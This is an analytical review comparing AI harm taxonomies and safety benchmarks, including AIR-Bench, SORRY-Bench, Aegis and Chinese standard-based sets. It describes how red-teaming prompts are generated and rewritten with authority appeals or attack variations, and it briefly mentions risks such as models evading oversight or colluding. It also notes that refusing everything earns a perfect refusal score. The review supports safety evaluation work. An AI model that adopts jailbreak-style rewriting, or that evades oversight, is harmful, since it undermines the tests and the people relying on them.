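Simply listing the terms would have produced 3 + 20 = 23 categories. Privacy and discrimination together account for 132 of the 314 leaf categories (42%), including all but 13 of the 145 in the legal group.

The researchers argue that crossing makes the taxonomy more comprehensive and encourages companies to consider risks they might otherwise overlook. They accept that companies don't usually try to prevent each of the 72 privacy violations separately. The argument has some merit, since a model could easily handle discrimination by race well and discrimination by caste badly, and a single category would hide the difference.

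But the paper also describes its leaf categories as risks that policies explicitly mention. When a category combines an activity with a characteristic, each appears in some policy, but there may be no policy that mentions the combination.

Crossing also creates a problem at the third level of AIR 2024. Under the definition from Nickerson and colleagues, activities and characteristics would be two separate dimensions, and every prompt about discrimination would have a value on both. AIR 2024 instead lists "discriminatory activities" and "protected characteristics" as two of its 45 third-level categories. It splits privacy in the same way, so four of the 45 are halves of two categories.

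### Writing prompts to fit the categories

AIR-Bench 2024, the benchmark that Zeng and colleagues built on this taxonomy, has 5,694 prompts. The team wrote them one leaf category at a time:

1. GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus drafted prompts for the category.
2. People reviewed and edited the drafts, and the models used the edited versions as a guide for writing more. This continued until the category had 5 to 10 good "base" prompts, most of which had gone through two or three rounds of editing.
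3. A model rewrote the base prompts in two ways, once in an uncommon dialect and once with an appeal to authority, such as a claim that experts endorse the request. People then checked and corrected the results.

Each base prompt presumably appears in three versions, and the total of 5,694 prompts divides exactly by three. That suggests 1,898 base prompts, or about six per leaf category. The benchmark is still large, but it contains far fewer separate scenarios than prompts.

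The team wanted each prompt to have a clear risky intention and a realistic setting. In the category for automated credit decisions, they expanded a bare instruction to judge someone's eligibility for a loan into a request about a named applicant with a credit score, an income and existing debts. This request looks like ordinary office work, so people who write red-teaming prompts might never think of it. The benchmark includes it because regulators worry about automated decisions.

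This procedure leaves no empty categories or uncategorized prompts because the team wrote every prompt for an existing category. This result therefore doesn't show that people's real requests would fit the categories.

Turning a policy clause into a prompt can also change its meaning. OpenAI's rule on professional advice has an exception for advice that a qualified person reviews, but a model usually has no information about whether anyone will review its answer. Under the benchmark's scoring instructions for risky advice, any answer that contains the advice gets zero, even if it includes a warning to consult an expert. All 22 models that Zeng and colleagues tested did poorly on this category, perhaps partly because the test is stricter than some of the rules behind it.

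The category on harm to workers changes even more. The executive order warns against deploying AI in ways that make jobs worse, for instance through excessive surveillance. One of the benchmark's prompts for this category asks for a memo in favour of worse factory conditions. In the executive order the harm comes from the employer's use of AI, while in the prompt it comes from the employer's plan, and the AI only helps write the memo. A test of refusals has to turn every risk into something a user could ask for, and some risks are hard to turn into requests without changing them.

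The categories also shape the scoring, because each leaf category has its own instructions for the model that judges the answers. GPT-4o wrote most of these instructions from human examples. A refusal scores 1, an unclear answer 0.5, and a harmful answer 0. To check the automated judge, five authors scored 1,716 answers by hand. Their agreement with the judge had a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Zeng and colleagues compare this with 0.69 for an earlier benchmark that used one set of instructions throughout. Tailored instructions probably help, but the benchmarks may also differ in other ways.

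### Why generated prompts need fine categories

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) argues that the number of categories in training data matters more when a model writes the prompts than when people collect them. To train a small guardrail model, its developers wrote their own safety rules instead of taking them from law, divided them into 2,940 subcategories, and generated examples for each.

The reasoning for using narrow categories is that a model asked for prompts about a broad topic such as violence will keep producing a few typical kinds. Asking separately for arson, assault and so on makes it produce a wider range. The detail of the taxonomy therefore limits how much a generated dataset can cover. Data collected from real users doesn't have the same limit, because users can ask for things that nobody thought to list.

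*HaloGuard 1.0* also warns that in a very fine-grained taxonomy, some subcategories may have too few examples, the boundaries between subcategories may be inconsistent, and the labels may contain more errors. The developers set a target number of examples for each subcategory, listed the legitimate topics people might confuse with it, and used another model to check the labels.

I would treat the argument as setting an upper limit on completeness, and a taxonomy can still fall well short of that limit. The 60 discrimination categories in AIR 2024 guarantee many prompts about discrimination, but they don't cover a harm that none of the 24 documents mentions.

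### Having a language model read the policies

Reading by hand limits how many documents a team can cover. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), a team that included two of the AIR 2024 researchers, automated this work in *POLY-GUARD*. They built a benchmark for guardrails from more than 150 policies in eight domains, including social media, finance, law and education.

An AI agent first finds the policy pages for a domain. It starts from each document's table of contents, follows links and cross-references, and collects the text. GPT-4o then extracts individual rules, refines them, and groups them into categories. This produced more than 1,000 rules in over 400 categories.

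Other models, chosen for their few safety restrictions, wrote examples that break each rule. The team also had each example rewritten as a harmless one on the same topic, to test whether guardrails can tell the two apart. Including variations in format and added attacks, the dataset has more than 100,000 items.

Poly-Guard keeps the rules as well as the categories, an advantage over AIR 2024, whose leaf categories are only short phrases. If a guardrail fails, its developer can see which prohibition it missed.

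However, the totals aren't comparable. Kang and colleagues build separate categories for each domain, because a privacy violation on social media differs from one in a personnel department. The same broad harm can therefore appear several times among the 400. Some of the rules also concern human conduct, such as misconduct at work, and have little to do with AI. This breadth suits a guardrail that screens all kinds of text, but a benchmark of refusals would need to select from the rules.

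Automation also brings back the problem that AIR 2024 tried to avoid. Someone reading the finished list would probably not notice if GPT-4o had invented a plausible rule or missed a real one. Checking everything against the original documents would take up most of the time saved, but builders should at least check a random sample by hand.

### Starting from one national standard

Sometimes a government document already lists the risks. In February 2024, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, one of the five Chinese documents that AIR 2024 draws on. The appendix to the requirements lists 31 safety risks.

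The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China (2025) later issued a national standard on the same subject, which took effect in November 2025. According to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, the new standard largely repeats the earlier document, with 31 risks in five groups, and is recommended rather than legally binding.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *CHiSafetyBench*, built a Chinese-language benchmark on the 2024 document, with 31 categories in five areas:

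| Area | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, age, health |
| Violation of values | 8 | Promoting terrorism, inciting subversion of state power |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Unfair competition, breach of confidence |
| Infringement of rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation |
| Requirements for specific services | 2 | Inaccurate content, unreliable content |

Although the categories came from the standard, many of the questions came from existing datasets. The team sorted multiple-choice questions from an earlier benchmark into the 31 categories and used search engines to fill the gaps, for a total of 1,567 questions, about 50 per category. The team also wrote or adapted 563 open questions that a model should refuse.

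Zhang and colleagues avoided questions written by language models, reasoning that models tend to produce risky questions they can already handle. This is a fair concern about AIR-Bench, but its average refusal rates ranged from 15% to 89%, which suggests that human editing can keep generated prompts from being too easy.

The open questions cover only discrimination and violations of values, which make up 17 of the 31 categories. The other 14 have only multiple-choice questions, which test whether a model can recognise a breach of privacy, for example, but not whether it would help someone commit one.

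Part of the difficulty is that the standard lists faults in training data and AI-generated text, and some of these, such as inaccurate content, are not things users normally ask for. Four of the 31 categories are also catch-alls, such as "other aspects prohibited by laws", which may be useful in a regulation but give a benchmark builder little idea of what to test.

*JailBench* (2025) starts from the same standard but expands the list to 40 categories with the help of security and language experts. *CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also has five broad and 31 fine categories, but cites three other Chinese legal texts, including the Civil Code.

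To fill those categories, the CHILLGuard team started with 20 keywords for each, used a model to expand each list to about 80, and collected about 480,000 texts from Weibo, X and Quora. Models turned selected texts into prompts. The team also added rewritten versions of real users' prompts, and the final test set has 51,745 items.

A taxonomy based on one country's regulations reflects that government's idea of harm. AIR 2024 points out that Chinese rules against content such as "subverting state power" amount to censorship, but it includes such categories because they appear in its source documents. A developer elsewhere may want to exclude those categories from the overall score.

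### What a law doesn't provide

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* argues that a law such as the EU AI Act creates binding obligations but isn't "an operational taxonomy". For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and secure to an "appropriate" level without specifying how to measure this or what level is enough. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) notes that the EU, US and Chinese frameworks don't require any specific benchmark.

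Eticas uses leaks of personal data, which it matches to seven outside frameworks, as an example of what is missing. An auditor first has to separate the ways a leak can happen. A model might reveal something a user typed earlier or reproduce personal data from its training.

The auditor then needs a test and a measure for each kind of leak. For the first, Eticas used published results for an early version of GPT-4, which had email addresses in its context and could reveal them when asked. The model revealed them in 0% of trials with no example of such a leak to imitate, 51% after one example, and 84% after three.

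The last step is to decide how severe those numbers are. Eticas's worst severity band starts at 60% for leaks of data from the conversation but at 30% for leaks of training data, because the user doesn't know that the training data is exposed. The model's 84% therefore gives it the lowest grade, an E. Eticas set these thresholds itself as a first attempt, and they don't come from any law.

Eticas sells AI audits and keeps most of its thresholds private, so it has a commercial interest in showing that turning a law into a test is hard. The example is still convincing, because two auditors could read the same law and choose quite different thresholds.

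The objection applies more to the taxonomy underlying AIR-Bench than to the benchmark. Eticas itself calls the benchmark a genuine step towards measurement because it adds prompts and scoring rules. But the scoring doesn't account for severity, so refusing a request about a political advertisement earns the same point as refusing one about a weapon.

Eticas also says the 314 categories are too many to work with. Its own taxonomy has 70 subcategories because it splits a risk only when the parts need different tests and merges risks that auditors would always test together. Under that rule, most of the 60 discrimination categories in AIR 2024 would probably merge.

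The objection applies less to China's standard than to most regulations. A 2023 draft, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, defines a pass rate as the percentage of samples that contain none of the 31 risks. The 2025 standard sets numerical thresholds for evaluations, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out.

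Lists of prohibitions also give little guidance on what a model should still answer. HaloGuard 1.0 and Poly-Guard pair harmful examples with harmless ones on the same topic. AIR-Bench has only risky prompts, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that refusing everything may not be ideal, but a benchmark builder who wants to penalise it has to write harmless prompts separately.

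## Which approach covers more kinds of harm?

The best-known evidence comes from the AIR-Bench team and favours the top-down approach. Zeng and colleagues checked three existing benchmarks against AIR 2024's 45 third-level categories. They chose that level as a compromise between the 16 very broad second-level categories and the 314 very fine leaf categories.

| Benchmark | Prompts | AIR 2024 categories covered | Coverage |
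|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 330 | 23 of 45 | 51% |
| HarmBench | 510 | 12 of 45 | 27% |
| SALAD-Bench | about 21,000 | 32 of 45 | 71% |

(The prompt counts come from Xie and colleagues, who surveyed the same benchmarks.)

These weren't weak benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues picked them for their detailed categories and careful data. They skipped some others because SALAD-Bench, which pools eight public datasets, already included them. Even so, 21 of the 45 categories appeared in at most one of the three benchmarks, and at least five appeared in none:

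- automated decision-making, such as deciding who gets a loan
- non-consensual nudity
- deterring democratic participation, for example by discouraging people from voting
- unfair market practices
- discrimination against people with protected characteristics

Zeng and colleagues are most concerned about automated decision-making, since EU, US and Chinese rules all recognise the risk in areas such as lending, housing and criminal justice. Red-teaming prompts probably leave this risk out because the people who write them imagine a user with bad intentions. Regulators also write rules for banks, which may have no bad intentions when they let a chatbot screen loan applicants.

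Someone building a taxonomy from existing datasets would merge the three benchmarks instead of picking one, so their combined coverage matters more than the coverage of any single benchmark. The paper doesn't report this figure, but it would be between 32 and 40 of the 45 categories (71% to 89%), because SALAD-Bench alone covers 32 and at least five appear in none of the three. At the upper end, the policy-based list would have a fairly small advantage.

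### AIR 2024 as its own reference list

The bigger problem is that the comparison uses AIR 2024 as the reference list, even though AIR 2024 is one of the taxonomies being compared. AIR-Bench was built to include prompts for all 45 AIR 2024 categories, so its 100% score was guaranteed. If SALAD-Bench's 65 categories were the reference list, SALAD-Bench would score 100% and AIR 2024 might not.

The study can still reveal gaps. If none of the three benchmarks tests loan decisions, that is a gap, whichever list led someone to look for it. But the study can't show that AIR 2024 covers more harms overall than its rivals, because nobody counted the harms that the rivals include and AIR 2024 lacks.

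It isn't a clean contest between policies and datasets either, because all three benchmarks took some of their categories from policies. According to Zeng and colleagues, HEx-PHI's categories follow the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, and HarmBench's refer to four company policies as well as research on misuse. SALAD-Bench labels its pooled prompts with categories from an academic framework and, again, the policies of OpenAI and Meta. (Two of the AIR-Bench researchers had also worked on HEx-PHI.)

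HEx-PHI is therefore close to a top-down benchmark, but it covers only half the list. Starting from policies evidently isn't enough for broad coverage, and the number and variety of the policies must matter a lot.

Other figures in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* suggest the same. The four companies with the broadest policies (DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI) each cover more than 70% of the 45 categories, but none covers all of them. EU law, even with its non-binding recitals, matches 23 categories, the same number as HEx-PHI. Individual policies seem to cover an even smaller share of the taxonomy's most detailed categories. For example, AIR 2024 lists 11 kinds of harassment, and no company's policy names more than six.

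AIR 2024 is broad because it pools 24 documents, and the coverage study compares that pool with one benchmark at a time. A taxonomy built from EU law alone would have covered less of AIR 2024's list than SALAD-Bench does.

Three of the five missing categories also appear in few company policies. Only Stability AI's policy specifically covers non-consensual nudity, only OpenAI's 2024 policy covers deterring democratic participation, and only DeepSeek's and Baidu's cover unfair market practices. A benchmark could therefore follow most of the companies' policies and still miss all three categories.

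A harm that few policies mention can still be serious, so these gaps can matter even if AIR 2024 found them only because it counts anything that any document mentions. In the Reddit posts that Rowe and colleagues collected in 2025 and 2026, deepfake abuse was the largest subcategory of misleading content, and most of it concerned non-consensual intimate images. Some people reported being targeted after a popular AI tool gained a feature for removing clothes from photos. AIR 2024 was therefore right to count a single company's rule in this case.

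The mapping also involves judgement. Zeng and colleagues credit SALAD-Bench with broad coverage of "representational harms", which usually means demeaning or stereotyped portrayals of a group, yet they count discrimination as missing. Presumably they distinguish describing people badly from treating them badly. That's defensible, but someone else might have given SALAD-Bench partial credit for covering discrimination.

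### Checking popular benchmarks against the EU's list

Prandi and colleagues avoid part of the circularity, because they took their reference list from the EU's Code of Practice and had no taxonomy of their own to promote. They asked whether the benchmarks AI developers usually report could show compliance with EU rules.

They reviewed the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and chose five benchmarks that these companies use. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very hard expert questions, and left out tests of pure coding or mathematics. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the Code's 13 capabilities and nine tendencies, and three language models were tested against those labels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, so they used it to label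 all 194,955 questions. A question could have several labels.

| Category in the Code of Practice | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Processing images, audio and other media | 9,502 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
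| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |

Two tendencies also had no questions: colluding with other AI systems and coming into conflict with them.

The large numbers are less impressive than they look. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. A single benchmark, BBQ, supplies 96% of the questions on bias. Most of the questions on images and other media only describe something visual in words, such as a geometric diagram.

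Some of the labels look wrong. Gemini marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and the same number as tests of hallucination. Prandi and colleagues conclude that the exam gives harmful use a high priority, but the high count seems much more likely to be an artefact of the labelling, since the exam mostly asks difficult academic questions.

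The validation can't settle how well Gemini recognised the rare categories. If only five questions in 194,955 concern autonomy, a random sample of 597 would contain about 0.015 of them on average:

597 × 5 ÷ 194,955 ≈ 0.015

Still, the zeros are plausible, since a school-style exam or a test of common sense is unlikely to check whether a model can copy itself.

For the same reason, the study provides little evidence about bottom-up harm taxonomies. None of the six benchmarks is a red-teaming dataset of the kind used to build SORRY-Bench, and five of them at least partly test knowledge, reasoning or truthfulness. The study shows that developers' usual benchmarks are poor evidence about the risks in the Code, but not that a taxonomy built from red-teaming datasets would miss those risks.

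The Code is also an awkward reference list for AIR 2024. None of AIR 2024's 45 third-level categories is about a model evading oversight or copying itself. The closest, "autonomous unsafe operation of systems", concerns AI running other systems without a human in the loop. The AIR 2024 researchers finished before the Code existed and deliberately left out company frameworks about dangerous capabilities. Their list would therefore score below 100% on the EU's list, despite drawing on EU law.

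Prandi and colleagues also use "coverage" to mean the share of all questions that relate to a risk. Loss of control over AI gets 0.4%, or 844 questions. Of these, 813 fall under misalignment with human intent, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. That leaves about 31 questions on anything closer to loss of control. Harmful manipulation gets 88%, largely because the team counted hallucination and bias as parts of it.

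### What Reddit users report

Rowe and colleagues built their taxonomy from user reports, without using any policies. Because these reports aren't red-teaming data, the taxonomy isn't bottom-up in the sense used here, but it does test how far a team can get by working from raw material without an expert list.

The work ran in four steps, all using a small Google model:

1. The model filtered 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, keeping 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI.
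2. It summarised each post and extracted short concepts, such as leaked passwords or excessive flattery.
3. It merged similar concepts in batches until about 43,000 remained.
4. The researchers ranked these by the number of posts behind them and gave the model the top 20,000, which it organised into 12 categories and 47 subcategories.

The resulting taxonomy fully covers 13 of the MIT AI Risk Repository's 24 categories, partly covers eight, and misses only the concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. Two researchers judged the matches separately and agreed on 21 of the 24 before discussing the rest.

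The Reddit taxonomy also has harms that the MIT list lacks, including unfair treatment of gig workers by the algorithms that set their pay, the use of people's data for training without their consent, and grief over a discontinued AI companion. Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent of that last category in any expert taxonomy they reviewed. They give examples of harms missing from the MIT list but don't score how much of the Reddit taxonomy it covers, so we can't tell which of the two covers more of the other.

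The cut-off in step 4 discarded about 23,000 of the 43,000 concepts only because few posts mentioned them. Rowe and colleagues' taxonomy has no separate category for weapons development, and it only partly covers the MIT category that combines weapons development with cyberattacks. When they went back to the data, they found some posts on the topics their taxonomy lacked, but too few to justify a category.

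Ranking harms by frequency ignores severity. About 8,500 Reddit posts concerned grief over AI companions. If another 50 posts had concerned weapons, grief would count 170 times as much, although one successful attack could kill thousands of people. Reddit posts probably underrepresent such harms too, because someone who gets help with a weapon has good reason not to post about it, and a disaster that hasn't happened yet has no victims to report it.

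The team could have reduced the problem by using its severity labels. It had already labelled each post by how severe the post's author seemed to think the harm was, but it ranked concepts only by number of posts. A builder could keep every concept with a high severity label, however rare, and apply the cut-off to the rest.

Building a taxonomy from data doesn't require a frequency threshold. In SORRY-Bench, one pooled prompt that fits no existing category can be enough to create a new one, much as one clause is enough in AIR 2024. De Sá and colleagues, however, set a threshold when they merged three datasets, and lost economic harm as a separate category.

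The count of 13 full matches also somewhat overstates the Reddit taxonomy's coverage for a benchmark builder. One of these is "exposure to toxic content", which Rowe and colleagues matched to subcategories on deepfakes, mental health crises and recommendation algorithms, and to the broader category of misleading content. None of the 47 subcategories is specifically about hate speech or child sexual abuse, both of which any refusal benchmark should cover.

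Eight of the 47 cover technical glitches and user frustration, such as outages and annoying subscription charges. The researchers deliberately made the filter broad, and when they checked 50 of the posts it kept, they judged only 35 to be about AI harm. A list can grow this way without covering more of what a safety benchmark needs to test.

### Reading SORRY-Bench and AIR 2024 side by side

SORRY-Bench is a better comparison for AIR 2024 than the three benchmarks in the coverage study because it also pools many sources. No published study checks how well each list covers the other. The matches below are based on a personal reading of the category names and descriptions, and others may judge some differently.

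The table lists the five categories that HEx-PHI, HarmBench and SALAD-Bench all lack, and shows whether each appears among SORRY-Bench's 44 leaf categories, as Xie and colleagues describe them.

| AIR 2024 category | Closest SORRY-Bench category | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Advice on discrimination | Full |
| Deterring democratic participation | Political belief promotion, including election interference | Partial |
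| Unfair market practices | Financial crimes, including market manipulation | Partial |
| Non-consensual nudity | Sexually explicit content | Partial |
| Automated decision-making | Advice on governance decisions | None |

SORRY-Bench covers one of the five, or four if partial matches count. The bottom-up list does better here than the coverage study suggests.

Other AIR 2024 categories have no real counterpart in SORRY-Bench. For example, SORRY-Bench has nothing on academic dishonesty or on harm to workers, which AIR 2024 covers with leaf categories such as "encourage undue worker surveillance". SORRY-Bench could include another leaf category, "misrepresenting voting qualifications", only within a much broader category.

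In the other direction, SORRY-Bench has categories for promoting a religion, promoting ethical beliefs such as vegetarianism, and plans for human elimination or world domination. None of AIR 2024's 45 third-level categories is about any of these. Environmental crimes such as illegal logging would have to go under "other unlawful/criminal activities", a catch-all. (This direction compares SORRY-Bench's leaf categories with AIR 2024's third level, so a narrower match could sit inside one of the broad categories.)

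AIR 2024 has seven times as many leaf categories as SORRY-Bench, but much of the difference comes from dividing the same kinds of harm more finely. SORRY-Bench has one category for discrimination, while AIR 2024 has 60. The 11 kinds of harassment in AIR 2024, which include bullying, threats, insults and trolling, largely fit into three or four SORRY-Bench categories.

Both lists are also broader because they include categories that many people wouldn't consider harms. Most people would see nothing wrong with a chatbot helping to write a missionary leaflet, and many would object to treating criticism of a government as "subverting state authority". If these categories count as coverage, a list scores higher for including disputed items.

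The two lists aren't independent. At least three researchers worked on both, and some of the datasets behind SORRY-Bench borrowed from company policies. If both lists include a harm, that may partly reflect a shared origin.

### Harms on nobody's list

A comparison of two lists can't reveal a harm that neither includes. Yu and colleagues looked for this problem in their review of 210 safety benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks with a scheme from risk management that asks whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it:

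| Type of risk | What it means here | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Established risks with tests defined in advance | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Risks people expect but don't yet understand well | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Documented problems that safety tests tend to overlook | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour nobody had foreseen | 2 |

Distribution shift, which happens when a model performs worse on data unlike its training data, is an example of an unknown known. Machine learning researchers have studied it for years, but it rarely appears in safety benchmarks.

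A taxonomy finished before testing begins covers mainly risks that are already known and understood, whether it comes from policies or datasets. Starting from policies has some advantage for risks people already expect, because a regulation can include a harm before anyone has written a prompt about it. It doesn't help with behaviour that regulators didn't anticipate. To find such behaviour, Yu and colleagues recommend more open-ended methods, such as having models generate new tests or letting several AI systems interact, along with ways for outsiders to submit what they find.

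They also recommend that benchmarks state what they leave out. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) explicitly specify which risks they cover. AIR-Bench is clearer than most about what it includes, since its categories are public and can be traced to named documents. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they used rules from only three jurisdictions and probably give too little weight to risks that matter more elsewhere. But their discussion of limitations doesn't name particular harms missing from the list, so a user who sees 314 categories could easily assume it is complete.

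Another weakness of coverage is that every category counts the same. Yu and colleagues propose weighting a benchmark's results by how often people make each kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They try this with AIR-Bench results for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, and request rates from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 84.8% of prompts for sexual content. In WildChat, self-harm makes up 0.05% of requests and sexual content 5.93%. The formula gives about 0.000011 for self-harm and 0.009 for sexual content, a difference of roughly 800 times. (The paper prints 0.0012 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

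By this measure, leaving sexual content out of a benchmark would matter far more than leaving out self-harm, which few people would accept. The weights have the same flaw as the Reddit ranking because they reflect how often something happens, not how bad it is. Yu and colleagues want the calculation to include severity too, but only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

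### Coverage without a neutral list

A coverage figure applies to harm in general only if the reference list is a fair sample of all harms, and nobody has such a list. AIR 2024 reflects what some governments and companies chose to prohibit, the MIT repository reflects what researchers chose to write about, and the Reddit taxonomy reflects what mostly young, male and American users complain about.

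It would help if papers reported how much each list covers the other. Suppose list A has 40 categories, list B has 60, and 30 categories in A each match a different one in B. A then covers 50% of B, and B covers 75% of A. Together they have 70 different categories. If a paper reports only that A covers 50% of B, without the length of A, readers can't tell whether A has any categories that B lacks.

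The overlap could even give a rough idea of what both lists miss. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Applied to the two lists, the same formula gives:

estimated total = (40 × 60) ÷ 30 = 80

That would suggest about ten harms on neither list. But the method assumes that the two lists are independent, and categories are copied from one harm taxonomy to another, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The method also assumes that the categories are about equally broad, which they rarely are. Ten would be closer to a minimum than a best guess, and even that would depend on how the categories were drawn.

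Many builders don't need a neutral list. A company that has to follow EU, US and Chinese rules can reasonably measure its tests against those rules, and by that standard AIR 2024's third-level list shows gaps in HEx-PHI, HarmBench and SALAD-Bench. A researcher who wants to know whether a new benchmark repeats older ones can reasonably measure it against a merged list such as SORRY-Bench's. Either would mislead readers by calling the result "comprehensive" without naming the reference list.

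## Which approach leaves fewer prompts without a category?

Nobody seems to have fairly tested which approach leaves fewer prompts without a category. SORRY-Bench and AIR-Bench could both report almost no uncategorized prompts, but the way each was built guarantees that result. Xie and colleagues revised the SORRY-Bench list until none of the prompts they reviewed required another change. Zeng and colleagues wrote every AIR-Bench prompt for an existing category.

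An in-sample orphan rate is the share of prompts without a category among those that a team used to build its list or wrote to fit it. Relying on it is like testing a machine learning model on its training data. A held-out orphan rate covers prompts that the team neither used to build the list nor wrote to fit it, which is the rate that matters when using the list on new material. No published study appears to report a held-out rate for SORRY-Bench's 44 categories or AIR 2024's 314.

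Comparing the two lists gives a rough guess, since each team built its list without the other benchmark's prompts. Three SORRY-Bench categories (promoting a religion, promoting ethical beliefs, and human elimination) have no counterpart among AIR 2024's 45 third-level categories. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts per category, so if none of the prompts in those three fitted elsewhere, 30 of its 440 prompts (6.8%) would have no category in AIR 2024.

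SORRY-Bench has no category for harm to workers, which accounts for four of AIR 2024's 314 leaf categories. If AIR-Bench's prompts are spread evenly across those 314, about 1.3% of the prompts would have no category in SORRY-Bench. Counting academic dishonesty and automated decision-making would raise that share.

These guesses rest on category names, and nobody has sorted the actual prompts. They also don't show that SORRY-Bench has the better list. SORRY-Bench has categories for privacy and discrimination, which make up 42% of AIR 2024's leaf categories, and this lowers its share of prompts without a category. Some of the prompts that AIR 2024 leaves without a category belong to disputed categories, such as the promotion of a religion.

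### What the "Others" label counts

In SORRY-Bench, the label "Others" covers neutral and unclear requests as well as prompts that fit no category, so counting the prompts under it wouldn't show how many lack a category. In their descriptions of the taxonomy and the classifier, Xie and colleagues don't report how many prompts received that label. It's also unclear whether the 3,656 sorted prompts in their pool include them.

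Even a published count of prompts that fit no category could be too high or too low. Suppose GPT-4 puts 100 of 2,000 prompts under "Others", an apparent rate of 5%. Reviewers reread them and find that 60 are just vague, which leaves 40 that fit no category, or 2%. But if GPT-4 also put 50 prompts that fit no category into ones that nearly fit, the real total is 90, or 4.5%. A review limited to "Others", like the one for SORRY-Bench, would find the 60 vague prompts but miss the 50 misplaced ones.

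The "Others" label covers a different mixture in *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), an Arabic safety benchmark with 8,270 prompts. *SalamahBench* mapped prompts from nine existing datasets onto a fixed scheme, the MLCommons hazard list. Ten of the 14 categories in one dataset, X-Safety, went to "Others". X-Safety mixes types of harm with styles of attack, such as role play. A role-play prompt could well be about violence, in which case it has no category only because X-Safety labels it by style of attack rather than by harm.

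The team added to the group in two other ways. They dropped the MLCommons category for specialised advice, because a disclaimer can make such advice acceptable and automated judges can't reliably check for one. Any medical or legal prompts in the source datasets therefore presumably lost a category. The team also moved a prompt to "Others" when a human reviewer rejected its assigned category, even if another category would have suited it.

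Abdelnasser and colleagues exclude "Others" from their average across categories, but they include it in the overall failure rate and report its results separately. A model could therefore fail every "Others" prompt without affecting its category average.

Adding more categories doesn't remove the need for a catch-all label. *Opir* (2026) describes a dataset for training safety classifiers whose taxonomy has 854 labels at its finest level. The taxonomy still has a top-level category called "other or uncertain", a name that covers both prompts that fit no other category and prompts that are hard to judge.

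### When annotators can write in a category

NVIDIA's Aegis datasets separate building the categories from testing them more clearly, and they come closest to measuring how many prompts fit no category when those prompts weren't used to build the taxonomy. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) took their main categories from existing moderation systems, including OpenAI's moderation tool and Meta's Llama Guard. Twelve annotators then applied the categories to conversations built on prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. The team doesn't describe using those prompts to draw up the categories.

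If a text was toxic but fitted none of the categories, the annotators chose "Other" and wrote in a category of their own. If they weren't sure whether it was toxic at all, they chose "Needs Caution". The labels came out like this:

| Label | Items |
|---|---|
| The 12 named harm categories | 12,455 |
| Other | 132 |
| Needs Caution | 3,461 |
| Safe | 10,085 |

Leaving aside the safe and doubtful items, "Other" makes up 132 of 12,587, or 1.0%. If every "Needs Caution" item were also an orphan, the rate would be 22%:

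(132 + 3,461) ÷ (12,587 + 3,461) = 22.4%

The true figure is probably much closer to 1%, because the annotators' instructions reserved "Needs Caution" for doubtful cases. But the separation isn't clean. The definition of "Needs Caution" that the team gave to its models also includes text that is "unethical or immoral in general", and "Immoral/Unethical" was one of the write-in categories. Some real orphans could easily have ended up under "Needs Caution". (The table also adds up to 408 fewer items than the total in the paper's text, a gap three times the size of the "Other" group.)

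The write-ins led to nine extra categories:

- illegal activity
- immoral or unethical content
- unauthorised advice
- political campaigning and misinformation
- fraud and deception
- copyright, trademarks and plagiarism
- economic harm
- high-risk government decision-making
- malware and security

With 132 items between them, they average about 15 each, and the team itself calls them sparse.

Ghosh and colleagues present this as the discovery of new categories, which slightly overstates it, because the annotators had a page of example categories to consult. In the follow-up, *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) explain that annotators could either pick from a set of suggested extra categories or describe the hazard themselves, and that the team later merged the descriptions. Economic harm and government decision-making are also categories in JailbreakBench, so at least those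 two probably came from the suggestions. In the follow-up's list, manipulation replaces economic harm.

The 1% is oddly low, given that none of the 12 named categories specifically covers fraud, malware or misinformation, which are common topics in red-teaming datasets. The choice of prompts may be part of the reason. Another part is the category "Criminal Planning/Confessions", which is defined to include "miscellaneous" statements that encourage or help with crimes. It has 2,979 items, or 24% of all items with a harm label.

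The Aegis team later ran its models on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 clearly dangerous prompts, and compared that set's categories with its own. The closest match for scams and fraud was criminal planning, where the models also put some of the prompts on violence and illegal items. Annotators of the Aegis data therefore had little reason to write in a new category for a fraud prompt, because criminal planning already roughly fit.

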